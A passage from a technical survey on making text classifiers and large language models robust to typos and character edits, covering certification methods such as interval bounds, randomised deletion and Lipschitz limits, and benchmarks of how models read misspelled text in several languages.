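Here $\ell$ is the usual loss, $y$ is the correct class and $z$ are the scores of the unaltered text. The scores $\hat z(\delta)$ are the worst the ranges allow, with the correct class at its lower limit and all other classes at their upper limits. The weight $\kappa$ starts at 1 and falls gradually to 0.25, so the network first learns the task and then learns to keep its ranges narrow.

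Huang and colleagues compared this training with three alternatives, using small convolutional networks that read characters. The attacker could make up to three keyboard typos on SST-2 and up to two on AG-News. They ran the HotFlip attack and also tested every text in the set, so the robust accuracies are exact. All figures are percentages.

| Training | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attack | SST-2, robust | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attack | AG-News, robust |
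|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| Random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| HotFlip typos | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| Interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

On SST-2, training on HotFlip's typos gave the highest accuracy under the HotFlip attack, but its true robust accuracy was only 25.8%. This was 49 points lower than its accuracy under the attack, because HotFlip missed most of the harmful combinations of typos. Training with interval bounds lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points but gave a robust accuracy of 73.1%, almost as high as its clean accuracy. On AG-News, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points, and its advantage over HotFlip training was much smaller.

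For the network trained this way, the bounds certified about as many SST-2 reviews as exhaustive testing did, with far less computation. They still certified a sizeable share when up to six typos were allowed, where exhaustive testing was infeasible.

These results depend on the small size of the keyboard-typo set. The method also covers only replacements, because the text must keep its length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted it to insertions and deletions by running every altered text through the network up to the layer that combines the positions, and computing ranges only from there. The adapted method takes as long as testing every text, and it works only for a single edit. An insertion moves all the characters after it, so the combined effect of two edits is no longer the sum of their separate effects, and stretching the shape doesn't cover it.

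Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks and expected the bounds to become looser with depth. They suspected that the distance between the vectors of interchangeable symbols also affects the bounds. In a parallel experiment with synonyms, moving their vectors closer together increased the number of sentences the bounds could certify by up to 33.2%.

### Voting on randomly shortened texts

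Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's layers. It runs an existing classifier, called the base classifier, on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the class predicted most often. Huang, Marchant and colleagues developed RS-Del, a version for edit distance, to detect malware. It deletes each element of the input, in this case each byte of a program, independently with probability $p$. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to text with any number of classes.

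Random deletion alone is enough to protect against every kind of edit, and replacements are the easiest case to explain. Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ words of a text. Now delete words at the same random positions in the original and the altered text, choosing each position independently with probability $p$. With probability $p^r$, the deletions remove all $r$ positions where the texts differ. The remaining texts are then identical, so the base classifier gives both the same vote.

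The attacker can therefore change at most a share $1-p^r$ of the votes. Let $\mu_y$ be the winning class's share of the votes on the text and $\mu_{y'}$ the runner-up's. At worst, the winner loses $1-p^r$ and the runner-up gains as much, so the winner stays ahead as long as

$$\mu_y-\mu_{y'}>2\,(1-p^r).$$

Solving for $r$ gives the certified radius,

$$r=\left\lfloor \log_p\frac{2+\mu_{y'}-\mu_y}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

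where the brackets mean rounding down. If the winner has 95% of the votes and the runner-up 5%, the fraction is $(2+0.05-0.95)/2=0.55$. With $p=0.9$, the logarithm is 5.67, so the radius is 5. With $p=0.8$ it is 2.68, so the radius is 2.

Insertions and deletions need a longer proof because they change the text's length. The proof compares the original and edited texts with the longest sequence of words they share. Replacements are the worst case, so the same radius covers any mixture of edits. With the votes above and $p=0.9$, that radius is 5, but it would be 6 if the attacker could only insert and delete words.

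Even a unanimous vote, which makes the fraction 0.5, can't give a radius above 3 at $p=0.8$, 6 at $p=0.9$ or 13 at $p=0.95$. A larger radius requires deleting more of the text, which makes the text harder to classify.

A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ possible deletions, so the method estimates the vote shares from a sample. In CERT-ED, 1,000 shortened copies determine the prediction and another 4,000 give a cautious estimate of the shares. The radius is then valid with a probability of at least 95%. For the base classifier, Huang, Marchant and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on shortened texts. The table shows their results, and its last column gives the highest radius that the deletion rate allows. LUN and SatNews contain reliable news alongside unreliable or satirical news, and Spam-assassin contains emails.

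| Dataset | Mean length (words) | Words deleted (%) | Clean accuracy, RoBERTa alone (%) | Clean accuracy, CERT-ED (%) | Median radius (words) | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 90 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 8 | 13 |

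RoBERTa can evidently recognise spam from about one word in ten. For at least half of the emails, the vote was so one-sided that the radius reached its limit. Film reviews of the same length had a median radius of only 2 and lost more clean accuracy. Huang, Marchant and colleagues explain that sentiment can depend on a single word such as "not", while evidence of fake news tends to be spread throughout an article. Heavier deletion doesn't always help. On AG-News, raising the deletion rate from 90% to 95% left the median radius at 3 and reduced clean accuracy from 91.7% to 87.8%.

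In these experiments the unit of deletion is a word, meaning anything between two spaces, so the radius also counts words. One edit can change a word into any other string, which covers every possible misspelling of it. A radius of 2 therefore protects against any typos in any two words. Typos that add or remove a space use up the radius faster, because splitting "movie" into "mo vie" counts as two edits, a replacement and an insertion. Joining two words also counts as two edits. A typo in every word of a news story is far outside the radius.

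The guarantee also covers many changes that aren't typos. Replacing "good" with "awful" is one word edit, so a film review with a radius of 2 keeps its predicted label even if that edit reverses its main judgement. A larger radius is therefore not always better for sentiment classification.

### Deleting single characters

The same proof works if the method deletes characters instead of words. The radius would then count character edits, as a Levenshtein budget does, but the shortened texts would be much harder to read. With 80% of its characters deleted, "The movie was miserable" might become "eowsr". An AG-News story averages about 240 characters, so about 48 would remain, scattered across the story. A given five-letter word would survive intact with probability $0.2^5$, or in one copy out of 3,125, compared with one in five under word deletion.

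Lower deletion rates don't solve the problem. Even with a unanimous vote, the formula gives a radius of 1 only if the deletion rate $p$ is at least 0.5. With votes of 95% and 5%, $p$ must be at least 0.55. At that rate, only about 2% of copies would contain a given five-letter word in full, and a subword tokenizer would split the remains of most words into unfamiliar pieces.

Deleting single elements works much better for malware because programs are long. On MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, RS-Del reached a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. With an ordinary majority vote, the formula requires deleting more than 99.4% of the bytes for a radius that large. A program of a million bytes would still have over 5,000 left, while a news story would have only one or two characters. The method needed on the order of a thousand runs of the network per program,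 whereas testing every edited version within that radius would take more than $10^{308}$ runs.

Word deletion can make character attacks less successful even beyond the certified radius. When Huang, Marchant and colleagues attacked RoBERTa with DeepWordBug, deleting 90% of the words raised the classifier's accuracy under attack from 43.5% to 56.9% on AG-News and from 61.4% to 81.8% on SatNews. These figures may overstate the protection, because the researchers counted any attack unfinished after ten minutes as a failure, and voting makes the classifier slower to attack.

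### Cheaper certificates with a weaker guarantee

Thousands of runs per text are too many for most filters. In November 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposed replacing most of this computation with a quick check. The method, ProxC, runs the base classifier on one randomly altered copy of the input and treats the prediction as robust if the predicted class scores above a threshold.

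To set the threshold, ProxC runs the slow certificate on a small set of unlabelled inputs, between 200 and 500 in the image experiments. The quick check can make a harmful mistake only by approving an input that the slow certificate rejects, so ProxC picks the lowest threshold at which this rarely happens. It targets a lower error rate than it guarantees, to allow for the edits an attacker may later make.

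ProxC guarantees that, on average over future inputs, its check approves an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped at most 5% of the time. This is weaker than CERT-ED's guarantee, in which 5% is the risk of an unlucky sample of deletions and applies to each text separately. Because ProxC's 5% is an average over texts, the check could be wrong much more often on one topic or kind of message, as long as it is right often enough on the rest.

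The average also assumes that the unedited inputs resemble those used to set the threshold. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the attacker must not control the distribution of unedited inputs. That is a serious restriction for a spam filter, since spammers write the original message as well as its typos and can send many copies of whichever message gets through. The researchers suggest uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the compute-heavy certificate.

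On images, certifying a prediction took one run instead of 1,950. Choosing the label still takes a majority vote of 50 runs, so the total fell from 2,000 runs to 51. Another test used ProxC on AG-News, with CERT-ED as the compute-intensive certificate, against an attacker who can only insert tokens. The table gives the percentage of stories that each method classified correctly and approved as robust.

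| Inserted tokens | CERT-ED | ProxC | False approvals by ProxC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7 | 66.3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 75.2 | 43.6 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 60.3 | 23.5 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 38.2 | 10.3 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

False approvals stayed below the promised limit of 5%. The quick check kept over three quarters of CERT-ED's certified accuracy for one insertion but less than half for three. A developer can recover the lost accuracy by running the slower certificate whenever the quick check rejects an input. In the image experiments, this combination took 829 runs on average, so it saved far fewer runs than the quick check alone.

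### Limiting the effect of each edit

A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function can change. For a text classifier, let $g(S)$ be the margin on the text $S$, the score of the predicted class minus that of another class. If $G$ is a Lipschitz constant for edit distance, then

$$|g(S)-g(S')|\le G\cdot d(S,S')$$

for every other text $S'$, where $d$ is the Levenshtein distance. Each edit can lower the margin by at most $G$, so the prediction is safe for $\lfloor g(S)/G\rfloor$ edits. With more than two classes, the smallest of these numbers is the certified radius. If the margin is 2.5 and $G$ is 1, the radius is 2. Computing the margin takes a single run of the classifier, and the result involves no sampling and no chance of error.

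The difficulty is finding a value of $G$ that is small enough to be useful. LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, finds one for convolutional networks by treating each layer separately. Levenshtein distance can compare the input strings, but the layers in between produce sequences of vectors, which differ by degrees instead of simply matching or not. LipsLev compares these with the ERP distance, short for "edit distance with real penalty". Write $\lVert a\rVert$ for the length of a vector $a$, and $A_{2:}$ for the sequence $A$ without its first vector $a_1$. For two sequences that aren't empty,

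$$d_{\mathrm{ERP}}(A,B)=\min\begin{cases}\lVert a_1\rVert+d_{\mathrm{ERP}}(A_{2:},B)\\ \lVert b_1\rVert+d_{\mathrm{ERP}}(A,B_{2:})\\ \lVert a_1-b_1\rVert+d_{\mathrm{ERP}}(A_{2:},B_{2:}).\end{cases}$$

Deleting or inserting a vector adds its length to the ERP distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. If one sequence is empty, the ERP distance is the total length of the vectors in the other. For example, if each vector is a single number, deleting the 1 turns (3, 1, 2) into (3, 2), so the ERP distance between these sequences is 1. Comparing them position by position would pair the 1 with the 2 and leave the last 2 unmatched, for a total of 3. The ERP distance therefore stays small when an insertion or deletion only shifts the rest of the text.

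Each layer has a constant, the largest factor by which it can multiply the ERP distance between two inputs. For the first layer, which turns characters into vectors, the constant is the largest ERP distance a single edit can cause. This is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two character vectors, whichever is greater. For a convolutional layer, which combines neighbouring vectors using a set of weight matrices, the constant is the sum of the sizes of those matrices. The last layer's constant depends on how much the weights of the two classes differ.

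Multiplying these constants gives $G$ for the whole network. If they are 2, 5 and 3, one edit can change the margin by at most 30, so a margin of 12 is too small to certify the prediction against even one edit. The product is usually larger than necessary because it is calculated as if the same edit had the worst possible effect in every layer. After ordinary training on SST-2, $G$ was about 129, and the method couldn't certify any of the validation reviews for even one edit.

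Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its constant throughout training, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below. The network then has to learn large margins under that limit. After training, they build the divisions into the weights, so the finished network is no slower than before. In the same experiment on SST-2, dividing by the constants raised certified accuracy from 0% to 7.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 66.6%. They also tried penalizing large values of $G$ in the loss. The resulting networks either gave nearly the same answer to every review or had almost no certificates.

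The next table shows their best results on AG-News, for a network with one convolutional layer and a clean accuracy of 74.8%. The attacker could insert, delete or replace any character.

| Method | Accuracy with one edit (%) | Accuracy with two edits (%) | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer (attack accuracy) | 62.2 | 46.5 | 7.3 |
| Testing every text (robust accuracy) | 62.1 | too slow | 29.1 |
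| Interval bounds (certified accuracy) | 29.1 | not possible | 31.5 |
| LipsLev (certified accuracy) | 38.8 | 13.9 | 0.01 |

LipsLev proved about five eighths of the true robust accuracy for one edit, roughly 3,000 times as fast as exhaustive testing. Interval bounds proved less than exhaustive testing and took longer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the sets were too large for the special training they need. On IMDB, however, interval bounds certified 61.5% for the most accurate network, compared with 31.4% for LipsLev.

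LipsLev did best on Fake-News, a dataset of long articles. One network had a clean accuracy of 95.9% over 1,000 articles, and LipsLev certified 88.9% for one edit, 56.3% for three and 4.3% for ten. Longer texts were also easier to certify within the other datasets, probably because a single character changes their meaning less. The AG-News stories that LipsLev could certify for one edit averaged 259 characters, and the others averaged 228.

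CERT-ED offers more protection than LipsLev on AG-News. Its median radius is 2 words, so at least half the stories have a radius of 2 or more. It misclassifies at most 6.7% of all stories, so its certified accuracy at that radius is at least 43%. One character edit changes at most two words, even if it adds or removes a space, so CERT-ED's certified accuracy for one character edit is also at least 43%, compared with 38.8% for LipsLev. Its clean accuracy is 18 points higher. However, it needs 5,000 runs of a much larger model, and each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

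### Why transformers are hard to certify

Neither interval bounds nor LipsLev can yet certify transformers against character edits, and BERT, RoBERTa and nearly all large language models are transformers. One obstacle is the tokenizer. A single typo can change the number of tokens as well as the tokens themselves, and interval bounds can't handle a change in length. To extend LipsLev, researchers would need a small limit on how far one character edit can change the token sequence.

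Earlier researchers certified transformers against attackers who replace words with synonyms, but these substitutions keep the positions fixed and allow only a few alternatives for each word. Removing the tokenizer is another possibility. In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues objected that transformers classify text poorly when they read single characters, but this objection is weaker for pretrained byte-level models such as ByT5, which perform reasonably well.

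The other obstacle is attention, the step in which a transformer updates each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors from the whole text. The weights depend on products of these vectors, so attention in effect multiplies the input by itself, and no single constant limits its rate of change for all inputs. The function $x^2$ has the same problem. Moving $x$ from 1 to 1.1 changes the result by 0.21, but moving it from 100 to 100.1 changes it by 20.01.

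Attention's Lipschitz constant can be bounded if the input's magnitude is restricted, but the bounds are large. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reports one that grows with $n(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, and with the square of the input's magnitude. For a text of 50 tokens, the first factor alone is 2,550. Newer bounds grow more slowly with length but still depend on the input's magnitude. A method like LipsLev would also have to multiply the constants of all the layers, and even a constant of 10 in each of 12 layers gives a trillion.

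Researchers have tried changing attention. One version computes the attention weights from distances between vectors instead of dot products. This gives it a Lipschitz constant, but the constant grows with the length of the text. Another design, LipsFormer, replaces every part of the transformer that lacks a Lipschitz constant. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider these designs more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

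Randomised deletion avoids both obstacles because its proof treats the classifier as a black box. Robust encodings avoid them too, by reducing the number of possible inputs until exact enumeration is practical. The table compares the methods that rely on bounds or votes.

| Method | Edits covered | Certainty | Cost per text | Usable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Character replacements; insertions and deletions only for a budget of one | Certain | First layer once for each one-edit text, then two passes | Shallow convolutional networks trained for the purpose |
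| CERT-ED | Any change to a limited number of words | At least 95% for each text | 5,000 runs | Any classifier, preferably trained on shortened texts |
| ProxC | Inserted tokens, in the AG-News test | At most 5% false approvals on average | 51 runs, after a one-off calibration | Any classifier that works with randomised smoothing |
| LipsLev | Character insertions, deletions and replacements | Certain | One run | Convolutional networks with normalised layers |

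## How large language models read through typos

Most developers who use a large language model as a classifier can't get a certificate for it, because the bounds don't work for transformers and voting takes thousands of runs per text. They rely mostly on the model to read misspelled text correctly, which it often does. A chatbot will usually answer "waht is teh captial of Frnace" correctly, even though its tokenizer breaks several of those words into unfamiliar pieces.

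### Rebuilding words inside the model

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions in which every character was a separate token, so "natural" became seven tokens. Two of the models lost very little accuracy, even though all three had learned from text with the usual tokens. The table shows the results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

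| Model | Accuracy, usual tokens (%) | Accuracy, single characters (%) | Highest word recovery score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8 | 93.3 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 93.3 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6 | 52.8 | 69.9 |

The last column measures how many of the original words reappear inside the model. A transformer passes each token's vector through a series of layers, and the vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. Yang and colleagues compared the hidden state $h_j^{(\ell)}$ of character $j$ after layer $\ell$ with the model's table of token vectors, $W_{\text{embed}}$:

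$$p_j^{(\ell)}=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_{\text{embed}}\,h_j^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. They kept the five most probable tokens at each character. If $\mathcal T$ is the set of tokens in the normally split question and $\mathcal P^{(\ell)}$ contains all the tokens on these top-five lists, the recovery score is

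$$R^{(\ell)}=\frac{|\mathcal T\cap\mathcal P^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal T|}.$$

This score counts a word as recovered even if it appears at the characters of a different word. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the word's own characters and reached the same conclusions.

Qwen had the lowest recovery score but lost the least accuracy, so a high score doesn't guarantee high accuracy. The timing of recovery seems to matter more. Gemma recovers most words in its early layers, while Llama recovers only about a quarter there and most of the rest much later. Within a model family, stronger early recovery went with smaller losses, and larger models did better on both. On the same questions, Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion.

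A word might be detectable in the hidden states without affecting the answer. To test this, Yang and colleagues removed it. They took the model's output vector $w_t$ for the token $t$ and subtracted its contribution from the hidden state $h$ of each of the word's characters:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(h\cdot w_t)\,w_t.$$

If $w_t$ has length 1, this removes only the part of the hidden state that points in the direction of $w_t$. The experiment applied the removal at every layer from a chosen one through the last. Accuracy fell sharply if the removal began in the early layers, but hardly at all if it began late. In Llama, removing just the few words recovered early caused a large drop. Starting earlier also means altering more layers, which may account for some of the difference.

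Another experiment blocked attention between the characters of a word. Accuracy fell substantially when the block began in the early layers, and blocking only the first five layers also lowered the recovery scores. Together, the experiments are good evidence that early layers combine a word's letters into something like its usual vector, and that later layers use the result.

But every word in these experiments was spelled correctly. The model only had to join the right letters in the right order, whereas joining the letters of "beuatiful" doesn't produce a word. Yang and colleagues found similar recovery when they split words into random fragments, which is closer to what a tokenizer does to a typo, but those words were also spelled correctly. Jain and colleagues treat typos and changes in tokenization separately in their experiments, because a typo also changes the visible text. Word recovery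 may well help with typos too, but these results don't establish it.

### Separating letters from noise

Splitting a word does much less harm than adding wrong characters to it. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tested both on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. For noise, they inserted invisible characters after every visible one, a method they designed to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. The phishing emails that Microsoft found used the same method but inserted invisible characters much less often.

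Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3-30B solved 94.1% of the original problems and 91.4% when each character was a separate token. It solved 43.4% with one invisible character after each visible one and 4.7% with two. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell much less, from 94.4% to 88.5% with one invisible character and 80.0% with two.

Visible letters can be more harmful. Inserting a capital A after every character reduced Qwen3-30B's score to 3.2%, because the tokenizer merged many of the A's with neighbouring letters into misleading tokens. When Zhuo and colleagues forced the tokenizer to keep all characters separate, this extra damage disappeared. An ordinary typo can create misleading tokens in the same way, but only in one word.

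Models sometimes write out a cleaned version of the problem before solving it. Zhuo and colleagues sorted Qwen3-30B's answers by whether they included such a rewrite. These answers again came from the model without its reasoning mode, on problems with one invisible character per visible one.

| Rewrite in the answer | Share of all answers (%) | Correct answers within the group (%) |
|---|---|---|
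| Correct | 22.4 | 93 |
| Faulty or incomplete | 44.9 | 28 |
| None | 32.7 | 33 |

Zhuo and colleagues point out that answers containing a rewrite, correct or not, were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for answers without one. But the whole advantage comes from correct rewrites, and the model may be able to correctly rewrite only the problems it could already read.

Prompting gives better evidence. Telling the model to remove the meaningless characters before answering raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example raised it to 78.8%. Llama-3.1-70B, which attempted a rewrite in only 5% of its answers, improved from 10.0% to 16.2% with the instruction and to 50.8% with the example. The instruction also mentioned the noise, so rewriting may not explain all of its effect.

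When the model cleans the text, it produces "the" as a single token, so it has probably identified the word before writing it, as word recovery would predict, rather than copying one letter at a time. Adding a long, irrelevant introduction to each problem reduced accuracy on noisy text from 43.4% to 5.2% but made almost no difference without noise. This suggests that the model isn't using a simple rule such as "skip every second character", which would work equally well on long texts.

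### How an edit spreads through the layers

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of clean and altered text layer by layer. The study used 300 Wikipedia passages and six small models, four versions of GPT-2 (from 2019) and two of Qwen2.5. In the smallest GPT-2, keyboard typos and random character replacements changed the hidden states more than replacing whole words, substituting synonyms or shuffling tokens did.

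They also measured how much the model's generated text changed, dividing the edit distance between the two outputs by the length of the longer one. This averaged 0.51 with keyboard typos in 5% of characters, but only 0.18 when 5% of tokens were replaced with random ones. The two rates aren't equivalent, because a 5% chance of a typo in each character affects about 23% of five-letter words.

Comparing hidden states has a similar weakness. A typo that adds tokens shifts every later token, so the measure compares the hidden states of different words. Chan and colleagues note that they can't separate this shift from a real change in what the model represents. The results show that typos disturb every layer, but not how much of the disturbance affects the answer.

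### What random typos cost

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* measures the effect on answers in 12 languages. Its typo generator, MulTypo, imitates people typing on each language's keyboard:

1. Choose a word at random, favouring longer words and skipping numbers.
2. Choose a position in the word, favouring the middle and end.
3. Replace, insert or delete a character there, or swap two neighbours. Replacements come from adjacent keys, and swaps involve only letters typed with different hands.
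4. Repeat until the number of typos reaches 10%, 40% or 70% of the number of words.

The researchers tested 18 open models from 2024 and 2025 with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They added typos only to the questions, never to the instructions. The next table shows how much of their score the instruction-tuned models (those given extra training to follow requests) lost at the 10% typo rate, averaged over tasks and languages.

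| Model family | Smallest model (%) | Middle model (%) | Largest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

Larger models lost less accuracy in two of the three families. *LANTERN* (2026), which tests several small models on English exam questions, also found that size does not reliably predict robustness to typos. Typos steadily lowered accuracy on the general-knowledge questions of MMLU but had no clear effect on GPQA, a much harder science test where weak models may be guessing anyway.

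In MulTypo's tests, typos hurt classification less than reasoning. The classification task was XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen's accuracy on XNLI hardly changed at the 10% typo rate, but heavy corruption still did considerable damage. Gemma 3 4B scored 55.8% at the 10% rate, 49.3% at 40% and 43.2% at 70%; guessing would give about 33%. On maths problems, the Qwen models fell from about 40% without typos to 27% at the highest rate.

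The losses varied widely between languages. At the 10% rate, Gemma lost 11.9% of its score in Russian, 10.6% in Bengali and 9.7% in Arabic, but only 1.5% in German, and it improved slightly in English. Qwen lost most in Bengali (17.5%) and OLMo in Russian (15.8%). The researchers attribute the differences to the amount of training text in each language and to whether the language uses the Latin alphabet, in which most training text is written. This pattern doesn't always hold, since Qwen lost slightly less in Russian than in English.

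Lighter typos do even less harm. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on seven French tasks, including rating product reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In separate tests, they removed apostrophes, removed accents and added keyboard typos. At the higher of two rates (10% of words for typos and accents, 5% for apostrophes), average accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points. Keyboard typos lowered accuracy the most, and larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones.

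The models' predicted probabilities also became less reliable, and here size didn't consistently help. This matters for a filter that blocks a message only above a probability threshold, because a typo can push the probability below it without changing the most likely class. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem by correcting the text first and rescaling the probabilities. The rescaling worked on text with typos even though they had fitted it on clean text.

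### Korean syllables and Japanese input

A single keystroke can do more damage in some writing systems than in English. Korean combines its letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks. Dropping the last letter of 감 (gam) gives 가 (ga), another valid syllable, while typing the letters in the wrong order can leave letters that don't form a block. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, added such errors to 35,030 multiple-choice exam questions. They altered between 5% and 25% of the syllables and left the answer choices unchanged.

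Accuracy fell steadily as errors increased. At the highest error rate, the worst type of error lowered the accuracy of EXAONE-7.8B, a Korean and English model, by 10 points. Its 2.4-billion-parameter version lost less accuracy from letters in the wrong order. Missing spaces had almost no effect on any model, although they bother human readers. Lee and Lee also tested two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (released in 2026), and errors inside syllables again lowered accuracy more than missing spaces did.

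To write Japanese, people commonly type a word's sound in Latin letters, and software called an input method editor converts the letters into Japanese characters. "Sanka" becomes the word for participation, but the typo "sanak" becomes two unrelated characters and a stray "k". *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) simulated this process for 384 multiple-choice questions and tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters.

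| Error | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9 |
| Two letters swapped before conversion | 56.2 |
| One letter replaced before conversion | 54.2 |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5 |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9 |
| Wide instead of normal letters and digits | 61.0 |

Only swaps and replacements had a clear effect. They reduced accuracy most on everyday-knowledge questions, where the average fell from 84.7% to 73.8% with swaps and 73.0% with replacements. Homophone errors made almost no difference, even when one changed "currently" to "original sin", probably because the rest of the question was enough to find the answer. However, the homophone test altered only words from a fixed list, so it may have left many questions nearly intact.

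### Whether reasoning or instruction tuning helps

In the multilingual tests, instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but didn't make models more robust to typos. The tuned models often lost as many points as the untuned ones, or more. Adding more solved examples to the prompt left the drop in scores nearly unchanged.

Step-by-step reasoning raises accuracy on both misspelled and clean text. Lee and Lee compared the model's direct answers with answers it worked out step by step after a warning about possible typos. The table shows percentage accuracy for clean questions and for questions with jamo in the wrong order, averaged over the five error rates.

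| Model | Direct, clean | Direct, typos | Reasoning, clean | Reasoning, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-2.4B | 41.9 | 38.4 | 45.2 | 41.1 |
| EXAONE-7.8B | 47.2 | 41.4 | 49.7 | 44.8 |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5 | 46.2 | 57.1 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 46.4 | 53.7 | 47.5 |

All four models did better with reasoning, but the gap between clean and misspelled questions narrowed only for EXAONE-7.8B. For Qwen3-4B, the gap grew from 4.1 to 6.2 points. Reasoning therefore seems to make these models better at the exam in general rather than at reading typos. Warning the models about typos without letting them reason had little effect or made them worse, and a Korean grammar corrector was no more reliable.

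Reasoning is slow, so Lee and Lee tried using it only when a question appeared to contain typos. They found that typos shift a model's hidden states in a distinct direction, whether or not the answer is right. A simple classifier trained on the hidden state at the end of the question could detect this shift. Given one clean question and one with a type of typo absent from its training, it gave the misspelled one the higher score 91% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. Using reasoning only on questions the classifier flagged kept most of the gain on misspelled text and shortened the output by about 37%. The method needs access to the hidden states, which companies that sell models over the internet don't usually provide.

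Reasoning models didn't handle typos better in the Japanese test either. Replacing a letter lowered the accuracy of the three reasoning models by an average of 8.4 points, compared with 6.2 for the other eight models. The reasoning models started from a higher accuracy, though, and both groups lost about 11% of their original accuracy. Mibayashi and Ohshima cut off the reasoning models' output after 1,024 tokens, which may have prevented some correct answers.

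### Random typos and chosen ones

All the typo benchmarks above place errors at random, so they measure average losses, not robust accuracy. Chan and colleagues instead compared random edits with deliberately harmful ones at the same positions. They used gradients to choose the harmful replacement tokens, much as HotFlip does for characters. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, GPT-2's output changed by 0.25 on their scale, compared with 0.18 for random replacements. The harmful edits did more damage in all six models. These results probably understate what an attacker could do, because they chose the positions at random and optimised only the replacements. They also replaced whole tokens, so the results don't measure the harm from deliberately chosen typos.

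The gap for character edits may be much larger. Two or three edits chosen by Charmer made Llama 2 misclassify about 95% of the film reviews it had classified correctly, while random typos in a tenth of the words lowered the scores of the French benchmark's models by a few points at most on average. The models, languages and tasks all differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But a small average loss from random typos is weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker who can keep trying.

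*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that tests based on lawyers' polished writing may overstate how well models help people who represent themselves in court. It cites performance losses of roughly 20% to 33% from typos and similar changes, but these figures come from a 2023 study of adversarial prompts on older models. The paper calls for measuring the effect on legal questions directly.

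*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with physicians at deciding whether patients could manage at home, needed an appointment or needed tests. The researchers changed the patient's gender or the tone of the message, but not the spelling. In cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the change, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. A study of misspelled messages could use the same check to distinguish typos that make a symptom unclear even to a doctor from those that mislead only the model.

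## What happens when edits fall outside the assumed set

Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser and Jones and colleagues' robust encodings were designed for attackers who change letters inside words. But attackers can also join two words, change a word's first letter, or substitute a lookalike character.

### Relaxing one rule at a time

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested both defences in 2024 by running Charmer against BERT classifiers for SST-2 reviews. At first the attack followed five rules, based on those in the two original papers:

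- Edit each word at most once.
- Leave the first character of every word alone.
- Leave the last character of every word alone.
- Leave words of fewer than four characters alone.
- Edit only lower-case English letters.

They then dropped one rule at a time and kept the other four. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

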